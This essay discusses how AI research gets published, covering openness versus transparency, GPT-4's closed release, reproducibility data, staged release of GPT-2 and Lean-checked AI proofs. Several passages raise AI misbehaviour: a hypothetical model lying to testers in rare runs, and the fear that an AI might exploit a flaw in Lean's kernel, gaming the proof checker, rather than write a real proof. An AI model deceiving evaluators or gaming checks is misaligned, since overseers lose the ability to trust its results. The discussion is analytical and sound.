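# Publishing high-stakes AI research: openness, misuse and transparent risk reporting

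## What AI researchers can publish, and how open the field is now

Artificial intelligence (AI) research developed with a norm of open publication, in which researchers make results freely available with enough of the method, code and data for others to check and build on them. Few people object to this norm for ordinary work, but they disagree about high-stakes research, meaning work that someone could use to cause serious harm, such as a new way to find flaws in software, and work that bears on how companies and governments handle the risks of AI. Some researchers would publish it like any other research. Others would review it first and release it in stages, or would withhold the dangerous findings. A more recent proposal would open nearly all research while guarding the models.

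Hardly any release is wholly open or wholly closed, so the two terms are crude. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, treat a release as separate decisions about what to share, when, and with whom. The decision about what to share itself has many parts.

### What there is to release

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives many pages of results but is still a standard example of a closed paper. The table lists nine things a team could make public about a new model, and what OpenAI did with each.

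| What a team can release | What outsiders gain from it | GPT-4 in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of the result | Knowledge that it can be done | Public |
| The idea | A direction to try | Public in outline: a Transformer (the usual neural-network design for language) that learns to predict the next piece of text, then further training on human feedback |
| The full method | The means to repeat the work | Closed |
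| Code | The means to repeat it quickly and exactly | Closed for training; public for the testing framework |
| Data | A check on what the model learned from | Closed, beyond a remark that some was public and some licensed |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A copy to run and alter without the developer's permission | Closed |
| Access to the running model | Use and testing, on the developer's terms | Available through OpenAI's products |
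| Test results | Evidence of what the model can do | Public, at length |
| The assessment of risk | Evidence of what might go wrong | Public |

A company can publish a result and withhold related details in the same chart. OpenAI wanted to show that it could forecast how good a large model would be before training it. It fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to small models that had used up to 10,000 times less computing than GPT-4. Here C is the amount of computing and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and it came out very close. But the chart shows computing only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can see that the forecast worked but not how much computing GPT-4 took.

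OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models together as its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight each carried. It also planned to show further technical details to some third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those two considerations against the scientific value of disclosure. This is a form of managed access, which means giving sensitive material only to vetted people, under conditions.

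Partial release was already common in AI research by 2019, mostly for practical or commercial reasons rather than safety. In that year, Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that few researchers always published systems that others could run, and that many papers lacked the models, data and source code needed for straightforward replication.

### Openness and transparency

Openness means releasing a model's weights, code and data. Transparency means telling outsiders what a team did, what it found and what it judged risky. A company can do a great deal of one and none of the other. OpenAI was fairly transparent about the dangers of GPT-4, though it kept the model closed. It published a system card, a document released with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The card covered disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, among other risks, and described how outside experts had tried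 to make the model misbehave.

Many developers offer open weights, which anyone can download and run. But Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that they typically release neither the training code nor a clear description of the training data. A user can examine such a model in detail and still not know what its developers tested it for.

The distinction matters for law because a government can require transparency without requiring openness. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study for the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. They named data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. A company could report on all of these without releasing its weights. But readers of a company's report have to trust the company in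 a way that people who have the code do not, which is why Bommasani and colleagues also wanted independent checks on what companies claim.

### How the norm arose, and how OpenAI left it

Machine learning's norm of open publication grew largely out of a dispute over journal prices. In 2001 the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* resigned together and founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which was free to read and publish in. By 2018 nearly all the field's main outlets were too. Like academics, company researchers spoke at conferences, posted preprints (papers made public before peer review) and sometimes shared their code. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, big technology firms had lured academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs.

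The publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal due to start in January 2019. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, coordinated a petition whose signatories pledged not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. The petition went online on a Saturday evening and had 2,160 signatures by Tuesday morning, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). By 15 May it had about 3,000, according to a *Science* story excerpted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018). The signatories also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors a fee. Dietterich's stated purpose was to lower the barriers for scientists short of money, not to address the risk that some results might be misused. The boycott is therefore good evidence of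 how strongly researchers felt about free access, but not of how they would treat a hazardous finding.

OpenAI was at first enthusiastic about open publication. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015), then a non-profit, said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. On a mission page from its first years, OpenAI said it would not keep information private for private benefit, but expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI still listed publishing most of its research among the public goods it provided, but said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

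According to Björkegren, OpenAI made the code and weights of its first GPT model freely available, released GPT-2 in stages, and from GPT-3 onward kept weights closed and training procedures secret, as did much of the industry. In the week of GPT-4's release, Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, rejected the earlier policy of openness in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023): "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." His reason was how powerful he expected AI to become.

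Safety cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4 listed competition before safety, and Björkegren notes that some observers saw the secrecy begin just as the models became commercially valuable. In February 2024 Semafor reported that the race to commercialise AI after ChatGPT had led the top firms to ask employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. OpenAI had forecast from early on that it would withhold some research for safety, so the real break with its original promise is withholding research for commercial advantage.

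OpenAI now makes different commitments. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), it pledges to use its patents only defensively, but the pledge does not cover anyone who threatens a claim against the company or harms it or its users. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), writing as chief executive, promises to put AI in the hands of as many people as possible and to explain any change in the principles. Under these commitments, the public gets to use OpenAI's products, but there is no promise to publish research.

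### How open the field is now

The fullest measurement of published work dates from June 2026. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, took all 56,800 main-conference papers from five leading AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) between 2014 and 2024. They had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text of each one. For every paper it answered yes or no to seven questions: whether the paper offered open code, used open datasets, explained how it divided its data for training and testing, gave pseudocode, and described its hardware, its software versions and its experimental setup. To check the answers, the researchers labelled 160 random papers by hand. The model's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, passed 90% on most items and was lowest on data splits and software versions. The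 52,328 papers that reported experiments, as opposed to pure theory, gave these shares:

| Share of experimental papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

This is a large change, and formal rules do not seem to have caused it. Four of the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, starting with NeurIPS in 2019, and the fifth introduced an optional statement. Coakley and colleagues compared the yearly trend for each item at each conference before and after these were introduced. The trend steepened in 15 of 35 cases, no more than chance would produce. Only the description of hardware clearly increased faster afterward.

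The figures make the field look somewhat more open than it is. A paper counts as having open code if it mentions a link, whether or not the link works or the code is complete. In an older test that Coakley and colleagues cite, Collberg and Proebsting could run the code from only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that shared it. A paper also counts as using open data if it relies on a well-known public dataset, so the 91% doesn't measure how many teams released their own data.

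The headline estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% is even shakier, because nobody reran the experiments. The researchers took success rates from an earlier replication study, 86% for papers with open code and data and 33% for papers with open data alone, and applied them to the share of each kind of paper in each year. In 2024, 64% of papers had open code and data and 27% had open data alone, so the estimate is 0.86 × 64% plus 0.33 × 27%, or about 64%. The two rates come from 22 papers, with six successes in seven attempts for the first and five in fifteen for the second. With seven attempts, the 95% confidence interval around 86% runs from roughly 49% to 97%. The reproducibility figure is therefore an educated guess, though the trend in sharing is solid.

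A bigger difficulty is that the study covers only published papers. From 2018 on, papers with at least one industry author were better documented than purely academic ones. Over much the same period, the industry share of papers fell from its 2018–2021 peak. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit to conferences mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, the published literature could become steadily more open while the most consequential research stops being published.

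In a July 2026 preprint on bioRxiv, John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research works, and his colleagues searched for the publications of all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued above $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. 许 (2026) described the results in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article for *China Science Daily*. The team counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, a sign that the firm had led the work. That left 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. More than half the companies had none. The top 5% drew over 90% of all citations, and OpenAI alone drew nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

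The count's main weakness is what it leaves out. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told the paper that many AI firms now publish through blog posts and technical reports, which Ioannidis and colleagues did not track. One such outlet is OpenAI's alignment blog. In its opening post, *Hello World*, the company offers research contributions short of full papers that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Ghosh thinks the venue matters less than whether a firm releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify its results. A count of zero is also ambiguous, since a company without papers may be hiding its research or may not do any. And the definition of a unicorn excludes publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta, which have published a great deal.

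Still, the concentration is hard to explain away, and the incentives are consistent with it. According to 许's account, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas observed that drug companies can publish and keep patent protection, whereas AI companies gain little by disclosing an advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer as a warning, because Google patented parts of the design but the whole industry built on it without paying. Transparency also seems to be declining. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported a study that found the industry was withholding key information.

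### Three terms for the risks of publishing

Commercial secrecy needs no special vocabulary. The safety case for holding research back relies on a few terms that people often run together.

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. For example, a program that finds security holes helps both engineers trying to fix them and thieves trying to exploit them. Biology and computer security have dealt with such work for decades. So many AI methods are general-purpose that the label applies to too much AI research to be enough, by itself, for deciding whether to publish. Whittlestone and Ovadya would also ask whether malicious people are paying attention, what skill and resources they would need, and whether the harm would be worth their effort.

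An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, such as a working recipe for a poison. A recipe that does not work is a different kind of problem. Even without the details, news that something is possible can be enough to lead others to look for a way to do it, and withholding code does not prevent this once the news is out.

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a model gives instructions that can be found in any library, the instructions may be dangerous, but the marginal risk is close to zero. This baseline changes as rival teams publish and older tools improve. Two people can therefore agree on how much damage a technique could do but disagree about releasing it, because one expects somebody else to publish it within months.

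## The case for publishing openly by default

Supporters of open publication think researchers should publish by default, making exceptions only when those who want secrecy can give a specific reason for it. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, says AI research "should remain open and accessible to all" but also advises restricting publication when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety.

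### Four arguments for openness

The most familiar argument concerns error:

1. Researchers make mistakes that they do not notice.
2. Other people can find those mistakes only if they can see the full method, code and data.
3. Therefore researchers should publish all of these.

In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) apply this to universities. They argue that scholars' authority comes from practices such as peer review and open methods, which make a claim trustworthy whoever advances it. They worry that researchers increasingly depend on proprietary models they cannot examine, reproduce or contest. Even if a few vetted reviewers would catch most mistakes, they will miss some that a large readership would find, because nobody knows in advance who will spot a given error.

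A second argument comes from security:

1. Attackers can often discover a dangerous technique for themselves.
2. People cannot build defences against a technique they do not know about.
3. A secret that one laboratory keeps therefore leaves defenders exposed without reliably stopping attackers.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that was far along in evaluation for a future standard. The company's unreleased model Claude Mythos had found the attack by extending well-known tools, so a hostile team might have found it too. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication warned engineers against using a weak scheme without exposing any users. The case for publishing is harder to make for software already in use, because attackers may exploit a flaw before engineers fix it.

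Supporters also argue from power:

1. Whoever alone knows how to build advanced AI gains a great deal of power over everyone else.
2. Secrecy keeps that knowledge inside the few organisations that can afford the research.
3. Nobody should trust so few organisations with so much power.
4. Therefore the knowledge should be public.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, quotes this as one of the company's original motives. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought the fear of concentrated power was justified. Recent complaints about concentrated power are more concrete. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, observes that only a few researchers, often those inside the companies, can use the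 best models. A group of mathematicians quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, warned that this "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

Publishing the research would not make everyone equal, though. Bostrom pointed out that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. Influence over AI would then follow existing wealth more closely. Someone might still prefer that to control by whichever laboratory made the key discovery, but that is not the goal Musk described.

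The last argument is about accountability:

1. AI research affects people who take no part in it, and they are entitled to a say.
2. They cannot object to, regulate or vote on work that they know nothing about.
3. Therefore researchers should not hide it.

Whittlestone and Ovadya raise a related worry, that laboratories could use misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves. Outsiders could not rule this out for GPT-4. Still, this is a clearer argument for transparency than for open publication. To judge a company's conduct, citizens need to know what it is building and what dangers it has found, but they seldom need its training code.

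### Bostrom's short run and long run

In a 2017 paper, Bostrom thought openness would probably be good for some years and might be harmful after that. By openness he meant releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

Bostrom argued that in the short run, free release lets more people use existing techniques at little loss, since one person's use of an algorithm does not limit anyone else's. He expected only a small gain because so much was already public. Over a somewhat longer period, the effect depends on incentives. A rule that forced every company to publish could reduce investment in research by making it harder for companies to profit from their ideas. Some incentives would survive, because the inventor of a technique has a head start while others copy it, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish and build a reputation.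 A single laboratory that chooses to be more open does not weaken everyone's incentives as a general rule would. Bostrom therefore thought that voluntary openness about basic research would probably speed up progress and do some net good.

His long-run analysis concerns AI at or above human level, which would bring two problems: getting the systems to do what their designers intend, and getting the people who control them to serve the common good. The main danger he saw in openness here was a closer race. If all the leading teams work from the same published ideas, none is far ahead. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished. A team with a two-year lead could add it and stay ahead, but a team with a two-month lead that did so would be overtaken by a less careful rival. Similarly, if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than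 an unsafe one, only a team with a large lead could accept the slower speed.

A closer race would also have the advantage of making it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. But Bostrom did not think many competing systems would necessarily keep one another in check. If their developers had all used the same published code, the systems might all have the same flaw. He also worried that a world with many independent powers would struggle to coordinate, which would be very dangerous if some future technology made attack much easier than defence.

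He distinguished between kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques and being open about goals looked good in both the short and the long run, but sharing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could do harm by making the AI race closer. His conclusion fits the accountability argument well and makes the argument from power harder to defend.

Bostrom called the analysis preliminary, and it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than data. The argument about racing also depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety. Someone who expects the leading company to use its lead to make more money has much less reason to protect that lead through secrecy.

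### Open checking in mathematics

Mathematics is a favourable test for the argument from error, because a complete proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. Sometimes the check is very short. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a tweet that he had used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. It says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then the map can be undone by another polynomial map. Such a map could never send two different points to the same place. The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

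- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check the determinant with free software and the two points by hand, without having to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or the model. Hammersley reports that the online community validated the result and that mathematicians such as Terence Tao were writing about it within a day.

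On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The quick correction fits the argument that open publication helps get errors corrected, but few results are this easy to check, and a more careful check before release might have caught a mistake that surfaced within a day. The three withdrawals also don't establish an error rate, because readers had hardly begun on the other manuscripts.

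About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who blogs as Xena, explained in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how much a reader can conclude from such code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a theorem's proof follows from the rules, but no program can check that the theorem's statement means what its author intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this gap "specification risk".

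Buzzard's example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon come to light. A formal statement that is easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

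Readers also have to compare the code with the paper. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

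### The Riemann proof

A much larger test of open checking was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof, produced with Claude, on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any human to read in full. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, using four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

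| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
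| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

The answer to the first question matters most. Because the statement was already in Mathlib, Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. Other theorems lack this advantage. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and someone has to read those lines.

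On the day of release, Andrew Sutherland (2026) posted a running log from MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so anyone could follow the checking as it happened. All 175,187 modules had compiled without errors. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the simplest way to cheat, adding the desired result as an assumption. One independent checker had finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped produce the proof. Readers don't have to trust his log, though, because the proof and the checkers are public and anyone can run them without Claude.

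Proof checkers are software and can have bugs. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, which he created. Some people feared that an AI system might exploit such a flaw instead of writing a real proof. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen one do this unless someone asked it to. He still supervised Claude in building a checker with its own consistency proof, which Lean's official kernel has checked. This proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and a compiler bug could still cause trouble, so the community runs several checkers and compares their answers, because they are very unlikely to all accept the same false proof.

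A certificate of correctness doesn't show that anyone understands a proof. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that nobody had yet understood the Riemann proof when the Lean community certified it. Lean also doesn't check whether a paper credits earlier work or follows the field's other norms. In August 2026, mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results, in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

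### Results from models that outsiders cannot use

Outsiders can check the answers in OpenAI's 722 math manuscripts, but they can't give the model the same problem to see whether it succeeds again, or try a slightly harder one. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), some mathematicians question whether they can build on the findings without the model that produced them.

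OpenAI had asked several mathematicians to join an advisory board. They instead set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has nine unpaid members. After a survey that drew more than 600 replies, the group published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on 29 September 2026. It asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If laboratories continue, the group wants them to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It also wants them to say how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

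The request about failures matters because a list of successes is weak evidence of a model's ability. OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is far more informative than the 372 successes alone, though it means little unless readers know how hard the other problems were. The company fell well short of the request on reasoning, providing summaries for ten results. It also declined to stop, saying in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that evaluating internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists faster and that it was working to release the model responsibly.

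This limit is tolerable in mathematics, because a theorem is true however someone found it, but it is much more serious for research on how AI models behave. Suppose a company reports that its model lies to testers in one run out of every 1,000. The evidence for a theorem is in the proof, but the evidence for this claim comes from runs on the company's computers, which the report can only describe. To repeat the experiment, an outsider would need the same version of the model, with the same prompts, tools and settings, and would have to agree with the company about what counts as a lie.

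Even then, an outsider could miss a rare behaviour by chance. A model that lies in one run out of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of producing no lies in 500 runs (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), so an outsider who saw none would have learned very little. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie. Publishing the transcripts would let readers check how the company had judged those runs, but not whether it had picked them fairly. Any policy that publishes the research but keeps the models closed, such as the proposal called total research transparency, has to deal with this problem.

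### The objection that nobody can recall a harmful result

Copies of a published result spread within hours, so a laboratory cannot reverse its decision to publish. When researchers are unsure how dangerous a finding is, waiting keeps both options open, which seems to favour caution even if most findings turn out to be harmless.

Supporters of openness reply that waiting to publish often achieves less than it seems to. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that if enough people want a technology, another group is likely to develop and release it anyway. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that doing so was either futile or a way to create hype. Secrecy also does damage that is hard to reverse. For example, a company that keeps its discoveries to itself for three years may build a lead that publishing later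 would not undo.

Supporters can also reply that suppressing a general-purpose method because of one bad use gives up its good uses. Bostrom was willing to make exceptions for narrow applications. For example, publishing the code for autonomous weapons seemed undesirable to him, and he had heard nobody call for it.

The reply that others would rediscover a finding anyway is a claim about marginal risk, so it depends on how soon a rival would publish the same finding. If the rival needs two years, engineers could use that time to build defences, as Whittlestone and Ovadya also acknowledge. The reply is therefore weakest for a dangerous finding that required a model or a budget that only one or two companies have. Secrecy would work in that case because of the same concentration that supporters of openness complain about.

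## The case for review before publication and release in stages

Some researchers want open publication to remain the default but think that certain work needs a check first. In pre-publication review, a reviewer assesses the possible harm before a result becomes public, and can change what the team releases, when and to whom. Supporters need only believe that somebody will use the delay to build a defence, even if the result eventually gets out.

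### A proposal from 2018

In February 2017, specialists in AI, computer security, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do deliberate harm. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) turned the discussion into a 26-author report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of it concerns threats, but they also asked whether AI researchers should delay or withhold some findings. Computer security already had a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

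Brundage and colleagues suggested that some AI research should be assessed for risk before publication. Their examples were work on computer security and on adversarial machine learning, which studies how to fool AI models. Reviewers would consider what might happen if a capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish. The less a team shares, the more skill and computing power others need to rebuild the capability, which makes misuse harder but also slows honest researchers.

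They also described two ways to share a capability without publishing it. In the first, customers use a system on the provider's computers and never receive the code. The provider can limit how fast they use it and forbid harmful uses. Most commercial AI now works this way. However, users can sometimes reconstruct a model from its answers, and the provider gains power. Some people at the workshop thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The second way is to share hazardous results only among organisations that keep them secure and perhaps accept random inspections.

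Brundage and colleagues thought that restricting code would only partly work, because some people would ignore the rules and well-funded attackers could steal the code. They thought less capable attackers would be easier to stop. They also left open whether formal review was premature in 2018, when few critical systems used AI.

They worried, as Whittlestone and Ovadya did a year later, that companies would use the danger of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. They therefore wanted anyone who adopted such restrictions to give their reasons publicly, so that others could evaluate them.

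### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI put some of these ideas into practice a year later. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had helped write the report, also helped write OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2 on 14 February. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could write several coherent paragraphs on a familiar subject, although it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. It is very weak by current standards but was among the best language models of its time.

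OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, saying that people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news articles, impersonations, abusive posts and spam.

The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew some other groups could rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but gave no date for releasing the full model. It did not announce a staged release until May. Staged release means releasing a system in steps and watching for misuse between them.

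| Release in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers a model learns) | Share of the full model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help this took, and how soon others would publish something similar. It also looked for signs of misuse and weighed the demand for beneficial uses. In assessing the marginal risk of releasing the second model, OpenAI judged that model riskier than the first but much less risky than the full one, and believed that many groups could already train something equally capable.

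Meanwhile OpenAI gave outside researchers managed access to the larger models, and by August it had four partner institutions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the generated text. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its output. OpenAI also published its legal agreement for sharing models for other organisations to use.

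In the first tests of GPT-2's credibility, 72% of one group of Cornell's subjects judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person chose which generated articles to show them, so the test measured what a propagandist could do with the model's help. OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious.

Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised GPT-2's credibility score by 0.65 points, but doubling the size again raised it by only 0.19. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This was a sensible use of a staged release, because most of the measured risk was already public by August. But the score doesn't measure how many usable messages a model writes per hour, which may matter more to a spammer than credibility.

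Detection turned out to be hard. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. By November it had one that caught about 95% of the full model's output. Even a detector with 95% accuracy can flag mostly human writing when machine-written text is rare. Suppose a machine wrote 10,000 of the million posts on a website. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be by humans. At 99.9% it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag only 990 human ones. OpenAI released its detector to help researchers, while admitting that this also made the detector easier to evade.

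The Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Outside research, however, OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

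Synced (2019) reported on 5 November that OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model with its code and weights. Other groups had already rebuilt GPT-2 or released larger models, but OpenAI still completed its staged release so that the field would have a full test case. It expected staged release and sharing with partners to become a foundation of responsible publication. In August, MIT Technology Review had reported that OpenAI considered both worth repeating.

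### The dispute over GPT-2

Many researchers disliked the decision. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Critics also objected that nobody outside OpenAI could fully verify the results. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* criticized the publicity. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, so many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The Next Web thought an accurate headline would have been that OpenAI had improved its text generator.

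Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, made a more careful objection. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He accepted strict controls on the most dangerous destructive technologies, because knowing that a virus exists does not protect anyone from it. But a deception loses much of its power once people know about it. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop made altering them easy for everybody, and people learned to be sceptical. Zhang expected the same to happen with generated text.

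He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. He later corrected part of this criticism because he had looked at the wrong file of samples. The unselected samples were closer in quality to the showcase than he had thought.

Zhang's argument from awareness supports announcing a technology better than it supports releasing it. The alarming headlines taught many people that machines could write plausible news while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. Zhang anticipated this objection, arguing that people build popular demonstrations with open code and that these reach a wider audience than a research blog. That may be true, but a company can also offer a public demonstration without releasing the model. Scepticism also does little against spam, which can succeed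 even if nearly everyone ignores it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company on the ground that fake media had never been easier to make and people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

Zhang's most useful suggestion was that OpenAI should commit to releasing the model by a specific date if it really thought a delay was necessary. This would have eased much of the suspicion about its motives, with little downside.

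GPT-2's release is weak evidence that releasing a model in stages prevents harm. OpenAI saw little misuse, but this might have been because the delay worked, because the model was not very dangerous, or because the misuse was hidden. Nobody could compare the result with what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. The case is better evidence that a staged release can produce information, because OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to study how credible people found the model's text, how reliably it could be detected, and how extremists might use the model. Some of the results affected OpenAI's release decision.

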